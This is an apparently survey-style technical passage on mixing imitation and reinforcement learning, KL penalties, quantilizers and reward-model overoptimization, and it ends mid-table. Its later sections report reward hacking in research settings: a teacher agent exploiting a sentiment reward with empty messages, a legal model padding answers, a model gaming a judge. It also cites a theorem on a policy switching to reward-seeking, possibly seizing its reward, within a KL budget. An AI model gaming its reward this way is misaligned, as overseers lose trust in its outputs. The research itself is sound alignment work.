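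Other current models are still trained in separate stages. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes SFT, then a short correction for repetitive text, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. To preserve earlier abilities, the developers took a quarter of the SFT tokens from data used in an earlier training stage. This is also a mixture, but it contains only fixed examples.

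## What makes joint training unstable, and what steadies it

A real training run can stall or collapse long before it reaches the joint objective's theoretical optimum. This can happen when one loss is much stronger than the other, when the reference policy is too confident, or when the demonstrations are too unlike what the model would write.

### Gradients of very different sizes

Imitation and reinforcement can be badly matched even when they favour the same answer. Take a model with only two possible answers. The demonstrator always gives the first, which earns a reward of 1, while the second earns 0. The model gives the first answer with probability $p$, which depends on one adjustable number $s$ (a logit) through $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Imitation raises $\log p$, and reinforcement raises the expected reward, which here is just $p$. The two gradients are

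$$\frac{d \log p}{ds} = 1-p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p)$$

The ratio of the imitation gradient to the reinforcement learning gradient is $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer. When $p$ is 1%, the gradients are 0.99 and 0.0099, so the imitation gradient is 100 times as large. When $p$ is 90%, they are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.09.

A fixed weight on the imitation loss therefore has a different effect at each stage of training. With a weight of 0.1, the imitation gradient is ten times as large as the reward gradient when $p$ is 0.01, but a ninth as large when $p$ is 0.9. Reinforcement updates also vary widely around their average. If the model makes eight attempts at a question with $p = 0.01$, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the question then contributes no reinforcement update.

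An imitation weight that works well early in training can do harm later. If the demonstrator is wrong and the second answer earns the reward, the combined push on $s$ with imitation weight $w$ is $(1-p)(w-p)$, which reaches zero at $p = w$. A model trained with $w = 0.1$ will therefore keep giving the demonstrator's wrong answer 10% of the time, however long training lasts. This is the main argument for reducing the weight as the model improves.

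Some methods change the weight over time. CHORD, which Limozin, Durech and colleagues describe in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, does this and also scales each token's loss by the model's uncertainty. HPT, which switches between the two losses question by question, produces a schedule that nobody has to design. Lv and colleagues found that demonstrations drove most updates early in training, then their share fell to a small but steady level. A model with 1.5 billion parameters relied on demonstrations for longer than one with 7 billion.

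The success rate at which HPT switches between imitation and reinforcement learning also affects the result. The smaller model averaged 41.9% on six maths tests when it imitated only after all eight attempts had failed. It averaged 38.7% when it also imitated after one success, and 39.0% when it did so after up to two. HPT used the two-success threshold for the weaker Llama model, so no single threshold is likely to suit every model.

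The evidence on fixed weights is mixed. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, added an ordinary SFT loss to reinforcement learning and got 40.1% on maths, worse than reinforcement learning alone (45.5%) or SFT alone (44.1%). But in a preliminary experiment, Fu and colleagues added the two losses with equal weights, and the model learned faster than with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *TSRL* (2026), a study of agents that learn one task after another, tried imitation weights of 0.1 and 0.5, and none of the four scores it reports for them differed by more than half a point, so the choice of weight does not always matter much.

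### An overconfident reference policy

Robot control provides the clearest case of a KL penalty that makes training unstable. A robot's action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the forces at its joints. Developers often clone a reference policy from demonstrations and represent it as a bell curve over actions, with a mean $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$ that depend on the situation. They then penalise the robot for departing from it. For an action $a$ and a penalty coefficient $\alpha$, the pull back towards the reference has a strength of

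$$\alpha\, \frac{|a - \mu_0|}{\sigma_0^2}$$

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the training gradient grows without limit as the variance shrinks. If the action is 0.2 away from the mean, the pull toward the mean is $20\alpha$ at a variance of 0.01 and $200\alpha$ at 0.001.

Rudner and colleagues found that the variance of neural networks cloned by maximum likelihood was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, where the networks had no data. A variance that small would be reasonable if the reference policy were accurate, but here it made the penalty strongest where the policy had the least basis for its predictions.

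In one experiment, researchers took a reference policy whose mean action achieved 60% of the best possible performance and lowered only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.005 and then 0.001. Smaller variances produced larger gradients and poorer, less stable learning. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

Neither extra regularisation during cloning nor averaging several networks prevented the variance from collapsing. A minimum variance of about 0.01 prevented numerical overflow but still kept the robot close to poor actions in unfamiliar situations. Using a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises with distance from its data, fixed the problem.

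In a test where a simulated hand had to open a door, Rudner and colleagues gave every reference policy the same mean actions and changed only how each one estimated its variance. With neural-network estimates, the hand succeeded at most 20% of the time, and performance later declined. With the Gaussian process, it succeeded almost every time. The Gaussian process added a modest amount of computing time for small datasets, but more for larger ones. With 15,000 data points, each round of training on a simulated running robot took 47 seconds instead of 12.

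These experiments did not include language models, and the exploding gradient does not carry over in the same form. It arises because the algorithm differentiates through a continuous action, and a token is not a continuous quantity. For the two-answer model, if the reference gives the first answer with probability $q$, the gradient of KL(model, reference) is

$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

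At $p = 0.5$, reducing $q$ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the size of this gradient from 1.15 to 3.45. By contrast, dividing the variance of the robot's reference by the same factor of 10,000 would make the pull 10,000 times as strong.

The underlying fault could still affect language models. A reference policy may be confidently wrong about prompts unlike its training examples, and the penalty adds up over every token of a long answer. That would slow learning or steer it towards poor answers, even without an explosion. Many developers of reasoning models avoid this risk by leaving the penalty out, as Yan and colleagues did.

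### Demonstrations the model would almost never produce

A developer can also treat demonstrations as extra attempts to be rewarded, alongside the model's own. The trouble is that REINFORCE averages over outputs sampled from the model, and the demonstrations come from someone else. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each demonstration's update by the model's probability of that output divided by the demonstrator's:

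$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim d}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{d(y)}\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

The correction is exact on average, provided the demonstrator could have produced anything the model might. For long outputs it is close to useless, because the weight is a product of one probability ratio per token, so a few demonstrations determine almost the whole update. Over 100 tokens, the weight is about 13,800 if the model's probability is 10% higher than the demonstrator's at each token, and about 0.00003 if it is 10% lower.

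Developers usually weight each token separately instead and cap the ratios at some limit (clipping). This reduces the noise but makes the average update wrong. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, tried it on maths problems that a Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. The demonstrations were correct solutions that the same model had eventually found through many more attempts, but they were still so unlikely that some token weights were around 0.001. The gradient later spiked in size, and the training reward collapsed.

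LUFFY, the method of Yan and colleagues, uses DeepSeek-R1 as the demonstrator. DeepSeek-R1 splits text into tokens differently from the models being trained, which would make its probabilities awkward to use, so LUFFY sets the denominator to 1. Each token's weight is then the trained model's own probability of that token. In the two-answer example, this shrinks the imitation gradient from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, the same as the reinforcement gradient. But the model then learns little from demonstrated tokens to which it assigns low probability, and these are often the most important ones for it to learn.

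Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the weight $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$. The new function is steep at low probabilities and flat at high ones, so it increases the gradient for unlikely tokens and reduces it for likely ones. The table gives the gradient on $s$ in the two-answer example, for a demonstration with an advantage of 1.

| Probability of the demonstrated answer | Ordinary imitation | Denominator of 1 | LUFFY's reshaped weight |
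|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Without reshaping, the model improved quickly at first, then levelled off and ended up performing about as well as with reinforcement learning alone. With reshaping, it kept improving and averaged 50.1% on the six maths tests, against 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone.

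Ordinary imitation (SFT) may work as well as a LUFFY-style loss if the developer limits when it applies. When Lv and colleagues replaced SFT with a LUFFY-style loss on demonstrations in their switching method, the average fell from 41.9% to 38.1%. Combining the two losses gave 40.3%. Another approach limits the size of the imitation update. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes TRAPO, which clips the SFT gradient to keep it within a trusted range.

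In PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues give the model the first part of a correct solution, ask it to finish, and apply reinforcement only to the part it writes, so the model never trains on the demonstrated tokens. For each of 1,000 hard problems, they made three versions with 40% to 80% of a solution filled in, and also kept the original. The model sometimes succeeds when it starts from a partial solution, so reinforcement has something to reward.

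The skill carried over to the original problems. With the same amount of computation, a Llama model trained this way had a solve rate about 45 percentage points higher than one trained with the best alternative, SFT followed by reinforcement. For a Qwen model, the gap was about 30 points. In the cases that Setlur and colleagues examined closely, the models were not just memorising the solutions. On one problem, the model gradually switched from the theorem that appeared in most of the partial solutions to one it had used less than 2% of the time.

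### Loss of variety

Reinforcement makes successful outputs more likely, so the model's attempts become more alike. Once all its attempts at a question get the same score, the model stops learning from that question.

Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem one time in ten. The first has an accuracy of 50% and the second only 10%. But given 64 attempts at each problem, the first still solves half of them, while the second solves 99.9% and so has much more to gain from reinforcement.

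Adding demonstrations can make a model's outputs less varied, even though we would expect the opposite. In Yan and colleagues' runs, the entropy of the model's outputs (how spread out its choices are) fell almost to zero after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning alone. It fell even faster when they added demonstrations with a denominator of 1, probably because that loss mostly strengthens what the model already tends to do. The reshaped weight kept entropy higher throughout.

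SFT before reinforcement can have the same effect. When Setlur and colleagues first trained a model on one solution to each hard problem, its single-attempt accuracy rose. But after about 100 rounds of reinforcement, the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts had begun to fall. Limozin and colleagues found no such collapse with about 46,000 demonstrations, and entropy stayed roughly constant during reinforcement. Dataset size probably explains much of the difference, since Setlur and colleagues expect that a much larger set of solutions would ease the problem.

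Switching by success rate also seems to preserve variety. Lv and colleagues gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at problems from three maths competitions, and HPT solved more of them than SFT, reinforcement learning or LUFFY did. But high entropy is not useful in itself. When Fu and colleagues ran SFT after reinforcement learning, entropy jumped as accuracy fell, and adding a KL penalty to the SFT stage recovered less than one point of the lost accuracy. They concluded that reinforcement learning had left the model less able to learn from demonstrations, which is a reason to do most of the imitation early in training.

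### Forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting to the KL divergence between the old and new models, but this divergence predicts forgetting less well in language models than in simple settings. A simple curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in their digit task and 71% in language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% figure, but the 71% figure is the better guide to chatbots.

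The training method seemed to matter mainly through how far it moved the model. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on outputs from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the new model learned and forgot roughly as much as the first.

A joint loss can also cause forgetting. In *TSRL*, adding a fixed-weight SFT loss to reinforcement learning helped an agent learn household tasks, but the agent forgot more of its earlier online shopping skill than it did with the study's own method, which applies supervision only when certain triggers occur.

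Replaying old data is the most direct remedy, and it worked in Song and colleagues' maths experiment with little loss of accuracy. Another method, MIFO, which Limozin and colleagues describe, freezes the parameters most important to reinforcement learning whenever training switches to SFT.

### Does joint training beat careful SFT followed by reinforcement?

Most papers on joint training for reasoning report that it beats the usual two-stage training. Limozin and colleagues reran the two-stage baseline in 2026 and found that software bugs had weakened it in several of those papers.

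The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, developers often split a batch of examples into smaller groups, add up their gradients and update the model. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed kept the gradient from the first group but silently dropped those from the middle groups. The other bug was that some programs averaged the loss within each group and then averaged the results, so if one group had 100 tokens and another had 900, each token in the shorter group counted nine times as much.

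Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average from 48.3% to 54.0% on a set of six tests, and the DeepSpeed fix accounted for most of the gain. A separate program without the DeepSpeed bug gave 53.8%. The joint methods ran on that other program, so the bug had lowered only the scores of the methods they were compared against. SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason, a learning rate one tenth of what the other papers used. Correcting that raised the baseline's score by 5.5 points.

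The table compares the corrected baselines with three joint methods. The joint methods' scores are as published, except for LUFFY on Llama, which Limozin and colleagues ran themselves.

| Method | Maths (Qwen) | Science and general knowledge (Qwen) | Maths (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement | 55.6% | 59.2% | not reported |
| SFT, then 500 steps of reinforcement | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
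| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% | 14.4% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 62.5% | 16.2% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 59.0% | 21.5% |

The two-stage method is clearly better on maths with both models. Even the version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning beats every joint method on the Qwen model, and it needs a little over half as much computation as LUFFY. SRFT remains ahead on science and general knowledge.

The gap is much larger for Llama, which had seen less maths in pretraining. After SFT, it solved about 60% of the training problems when reinforcement began, whereas under LUFFY it started near zero and barely improved over 500 steps. This fits the two-answer example, since reinforcement contributes very little while the model almost always fails. SFT gets the model past that stage before the developer uses any compute to sample its answers.

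The replication has limits. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five joint methods they compared, once each, and their LUFFY run on Qwen scored 46.3%, below the published 50.1%. Three of the joint methods used a different prompt format on Llama, which may account for part of that gap. The models were small and trained only on maths.

Some evidence still favours combining the two. The 2026 survey argues that separate stages let the bias from SFT grow too large, and Fu and colleagues saw accuracy dip at the start of reinforcement after a long SFT stage. The dip is not inevitable, because Limozin and colleagues' Qwen model began reinforcement with a success rate above 80% on the training problems and kept improving. *TSRL* is more favourable to joint training. With an imitation weight of 0.1, one of its four scores was 11 points higher than with SFT followed by reinforcement, and the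 others were equal, slightly higher or up to two points lower. Song and colleagues also found an advantage in mixing the data throughout training, which the replication doesn't cover.

For a developer with tens of thousands of good worked solutions, careful SFT followed by reinforcement learning is the better-supported choice for maths. PrefixRL did better than that sequence on problems the model almost never solves, but it uses demonstrations as part of the prompt and has no imitation loss. None of these papers tested adding a joint stage after well-tuned SFT, so such a stage might still improve on the two-stage result.

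## How far imitation restrains a model that chases a flawed reward

In most of the maths experiments, a program could check the answer. When the reward is flawed, imitation is also used to keep the model away from behaviour that scores well but that no demonstrator would show. The hope is that a model kept close to a demonstrator who almost never does something terrible will almost never do it either, but whether this holds depends on how closeness is defined.

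Suppose the demonstrator does something terrible in one task out of a million, and training keeps KL(model, demonstrator) at or below 1 nat, the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms. If the model does the terrible thing with probability $\delta$ and otherwise behaves like the demonstrator, the divergence is

$$\delta \ln\frac{\delta}{10^{-6}} + (1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-10^{-6}}$$

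The divergence reaches 1 nat when $\delta$ is about 9.5%, so a limit of 1 nat allows the model to do something in almost a tenth of all tasks that the demonstrator does in only one in a million. The limit completely rules out only things the demonstrator never does, because giving them any probability makes the divergence infinite.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method with a much stronger guarantee. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the person would take each one. If $D(a)$ is the demonstrator's probability of action $a$, the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ is at most $D(a)/q$. For any cost $C(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

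$$\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,C(a)$$

The developer does not have to know what the harm is, as long as it is rare enough or small enough in the demonstrator's own behaviour.

Suppose a fund manager is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 trading plans, one of which would lose £1 million, a loss its score doesn't reflect. The table shows the worst case, in which that plan has the highest score, and is based on scores that follow a bell curve.

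| Rule | Plans to choose from | Expected hidden loss | Average score, in standard deviations above the manager's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the manager | 1,000 | £1,000 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 100 | £10,000 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 10 | £100,000 | 2.64 |
| Best plan only | 1 | £1,000,000 | 3.24 |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the score by about half and the possible loss tenfold. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on possible loss achieves a higher expected score.

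The guarantee is weakest for tasks that are hard for the demonstrator. If only one in a billion of a person's attempts would succeed, $q$ has to be about one in a billion, and the bound loosens by a factor of a billion. The factors multiply when the model quantilizes each step separately. Even keeping the top 90% at each of 100 steps allows a factor of about 38,000. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the model then has to sample about 100 complete plans to find one in the top 1%.

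Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee fails. The guarantee allows the score to overrate actions, but not to underrate them by much. Suppose the score misses a benefit of 10 in half of the demonstrator's actions and a harm of 10 in the other half. The demonstrator's average hidden cost is then zero, but the top-scoring actions might all be harmful. If the score's error has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

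Carey also notes that picking the single action with the best weighted sum of imitation and reward can lead to unlimited losses, because the demonstrator might never take that action. An added cross-entropy loss has a similar weakness, since it did almost nothing to keep the overrated answer rare in the three-answer example.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel and stay upright. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations. They outperformed reinforcement learning on the real aim in all three games, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. In the hopping game, the quantilizer trained on the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially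 better than plain imitation. A network trained this way only approximates a quantilizer, and the top 1% of a few thousand runs is very little data.

### When the reference is only a copy

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that the developer has the demonstrator's actual probabilities, but in practice the reference policy is a trained imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference could make a KL limit ineffective once models are capable enough. Cohen and Hutter, who both worked on the paper, regard pure imitation as probably safe. The danger here comes from adding a reward.

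Imitation training makes KL(demonstrator, copy) small, and the penalty in reinforcement learning makes KL(model, copy) small, but neither makes KL(model, demonstrator) small. Suppose the copy does something 0.5% of the time that the demonstrator never does. KL(demonstrator, copy) is only 0.005 nats, so the copy is excellent by this measure. A model that also does it 0.5% of the time can have zero divergence from the copy, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. If the penalty allowed a divergence of 1 nat from the copy, the model could do it about 30% of the time.

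A better-trained copy would give the act less than 0.5%, but Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal learner must assign some probability to some acts the demonstrator would never do. Their ideal learner considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. A program of $n$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler explanations count for more, and each program then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. The learner's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

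We now choose an event that has never happened, such as the first time the model is about to email the White House. Every program in the list has a twin that behaves identically until that event and then pursues maximum reward. The twin is $\Delta$ bits longer because it needs code to describe the event, the reward and a target level of reward, plus a small fixed amount to join the parts together. It therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. The two have made the same predictions so far, so past data cannot change that ratio.

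When the event happens, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, so the copy gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least that much probability. A model that switches to this behaviour has a divergence from the copy of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}, \text{copy}) \le \Delta \ln 2$$

This is Theorem 1, in the slightly tighter form its proof supports. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the switch adds at most 69 nats of divergence, no matter how long the model seeks reward afterwards. Over 10,000 tokens, this averages 0.007 nats per token, which would look harmless on a training chart. The model can also imitate the copy perfectly until the event occurs, leaving the whole divergence budget for afterwards.

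More demonstrations hardly help. Some simple events occur during them, but others are always still to come, such as the trillionth step, which is easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

The theorem describes a learner that no computer could run exactly, and it proves that a reward-seeking policy exists within the KL budget, not that training would find it. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward would require something terrible, such as seizing control of the reward. The argument also relies on the fact that a model can make unlikely behaviour much more likely with only a small increase in KL divergence. A quantilizer that used the same copy with $q = 0.1$ could make the switch at most ten times as likely as the copy does, so the switch would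 still be very rare if $\Delta$ is large.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They had Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, play a student in a written conversation. The agent played the teacher, and a small sentiment model set its reward by scoring how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1. Mixtral was also the reference policy. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

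A fixed penalty on each token was hard to tune. Either it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a high-reward strategy, or the agent never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a set KL budget over the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The 20-nat agents learned to send empty messages. The student also answered with silence, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each time. The agents also changed from double to single line spacing, so that more replies fitted into 256 tokens. They used much of the budget on the first few messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agents could not keep the conversation entirely silent, but they still made it much closer to silent. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained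 model's teaching to the 20-nat agents' in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agents' in 85%.

With a budget of 10 nats, a model can always do what the reference does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the reference that imitates them, as the theory predicts. But nobody counted such conversations, and there were only three usable agents at each budget.

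When the conversation was twice as long but the total divergence budget was the same, the proportion of empty messages stayed about level for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat ones. The average divergence per token halved, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the longer conversations were safer.

### A copy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitation model with a cautious one. The cautious model keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of those explanations. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the model stops and asks a person what to do.

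Suppose two explanations remain and both are equally plausible.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second explanation | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Ordinary copy | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Cautious copy | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If the first explanation is true, the demonstrator never takes action C. The ordinary copy gives it a 10% probability, which a reward could amplify, while the cautious copy gives it 0%. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the cautious copy never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. KL(model, cautious copy) is therefore at least as large as KL(model, demonstrator), so any upper limit on the first also applies to the second. The developer can keep more explanations to make it as likely as desired that the true one stays in the set.

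The drawback is that someone has to be available to answer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda showed earlier that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time steps, is finite. Requests must therefore become rare but need not stop. For example, a probability of asking that falls as $t^{-0.4}$ satisfies the theorem and produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. Keeping more explanations also leads to more disagreement and more requests.

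The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build this copy at a practical scale. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on them where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. The method also doesn't protect against anything the demonstrators sometimes do.

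### Measuring overoptimization

Later work builds on measurements from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked the large model's score for the policy, which they called the gold score.

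The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of KL(model, starting model), the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Best-of-$n$ means drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

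Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so an amount of KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

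The decline also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

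$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Beyond about $\ln M$, a larger budget adds no true reward and risks overoptimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles $\ln M$, so a thousand times as much data justifies roughly twice the budget.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and clearly not as $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, though plain $\ln M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiments selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the law still needs a test with reinforcement learning.

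Other recent tests have given different results on how much a KL penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to get high ratings from a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the trained models had exploited the weaker judge to a similar degree.

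In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a KL penalty stayed stable, while training that only rewarded varied outputs was fragile and in one case overoptimized severely. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a policy trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model had been trained further to stop it overrating answers, the policy did better without the penalty. The benefit of a penalty thus seems to depend on how easy the reward is to exploit.

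*Chasing the Tail* (2025) adds that it matters which answers the reward model scores wrongly. If it is wrong about the best answers, results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows, because optimisation pushes the policy towards those answers. Average accuracy on a test set could fail to reveal this, since few test answers are that good.

In an extreme case, a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model provides hardly any protection against a flawed reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and length but ignored correctness. Accuracy fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer. The answer was supposed to come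 last, and responses grew so long that they hit the 256-token limit before reaching it. Writing at length is normal for a language model, so a penalty on unusual text did little to prevent it. A higher token limit might have left room for an answer, but Sahoo and Shenk have not yet tested this.

Developers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it, while those of Kimi K2 kept a version of it. In the paper's experiments, a penalty on large gradients worked better than either choice.

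### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* which kinds of reward error a KL penalty can handle. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They found that the answer depends on how often the error is extremely large. Extreme values are very rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, but in a heavy-tailed one, such as the sizes of cities or earthquakes, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

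Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can reach any average reward at any KL divergence above zero. For example, suppose the reference policy produces an output with a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and that these huge rewards are pure error. A model that raises this probability to $10/t$ gains at least about 10 in average reward. With $t = 1{,}000$, it produces such outputs 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.08. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence is only 0.00015. The gain in reward is just as large, even though almost all the outputs are the same as before and the rest are no better.

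More reassuringly, they prove that if the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets the true quality grow without limit.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. A direct search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best text it found in 1% of answers would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02. But the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and a future reward based on sales or clicks might have heavy tails even if today's reward models do not. Putting an upper and lower limit on the reward removes the heavy-tailed problem.

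### Other measures of closeness

A developer can also measure closeness in a way that punishes rare outputs more. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two probabilities where KL averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

The table shows how far four limits restrain an act that the reference policy performs once in a million tasks. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ exactly meets each limit, so all four allow at least that much optimisation. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event.

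| Limit on the model | Highest possible chance of the act |
|---|---|
| Nothing more than 10 times as likely as under the reference | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | 20% |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.9 | 90% |

Limiting total variation distance from the reference model is a much worse restraint than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference model imitates perfectly. If the developer fears extreme reward-seeking, all the change this limit permits goes toward that behaviour.

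Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a chi-squared penalty from a definition of a reasonable proxy. They require the proxy to have a correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations and actions the reference policy produces, and allow it to be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. If $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference, the model should maximise

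$$\text{proxy reward} - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

If the gain in proxy reward is larger than the penalty, the true reward must have improved too. At a correlation of $r = 0.8$ the penalty's coefficient is $0.6\sigma$, and at $r = 0.95$ it is $0.31\sigma$. A developer has to estimate $r$, which is hard when the true reward is unknown.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the policies reach each situation as well as what they do there. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy in its individual actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Comparing glucose levels under the two policies reveals the difference.

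The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the first two columns are in thousands.

| Training | Diabetes care | Traffic control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
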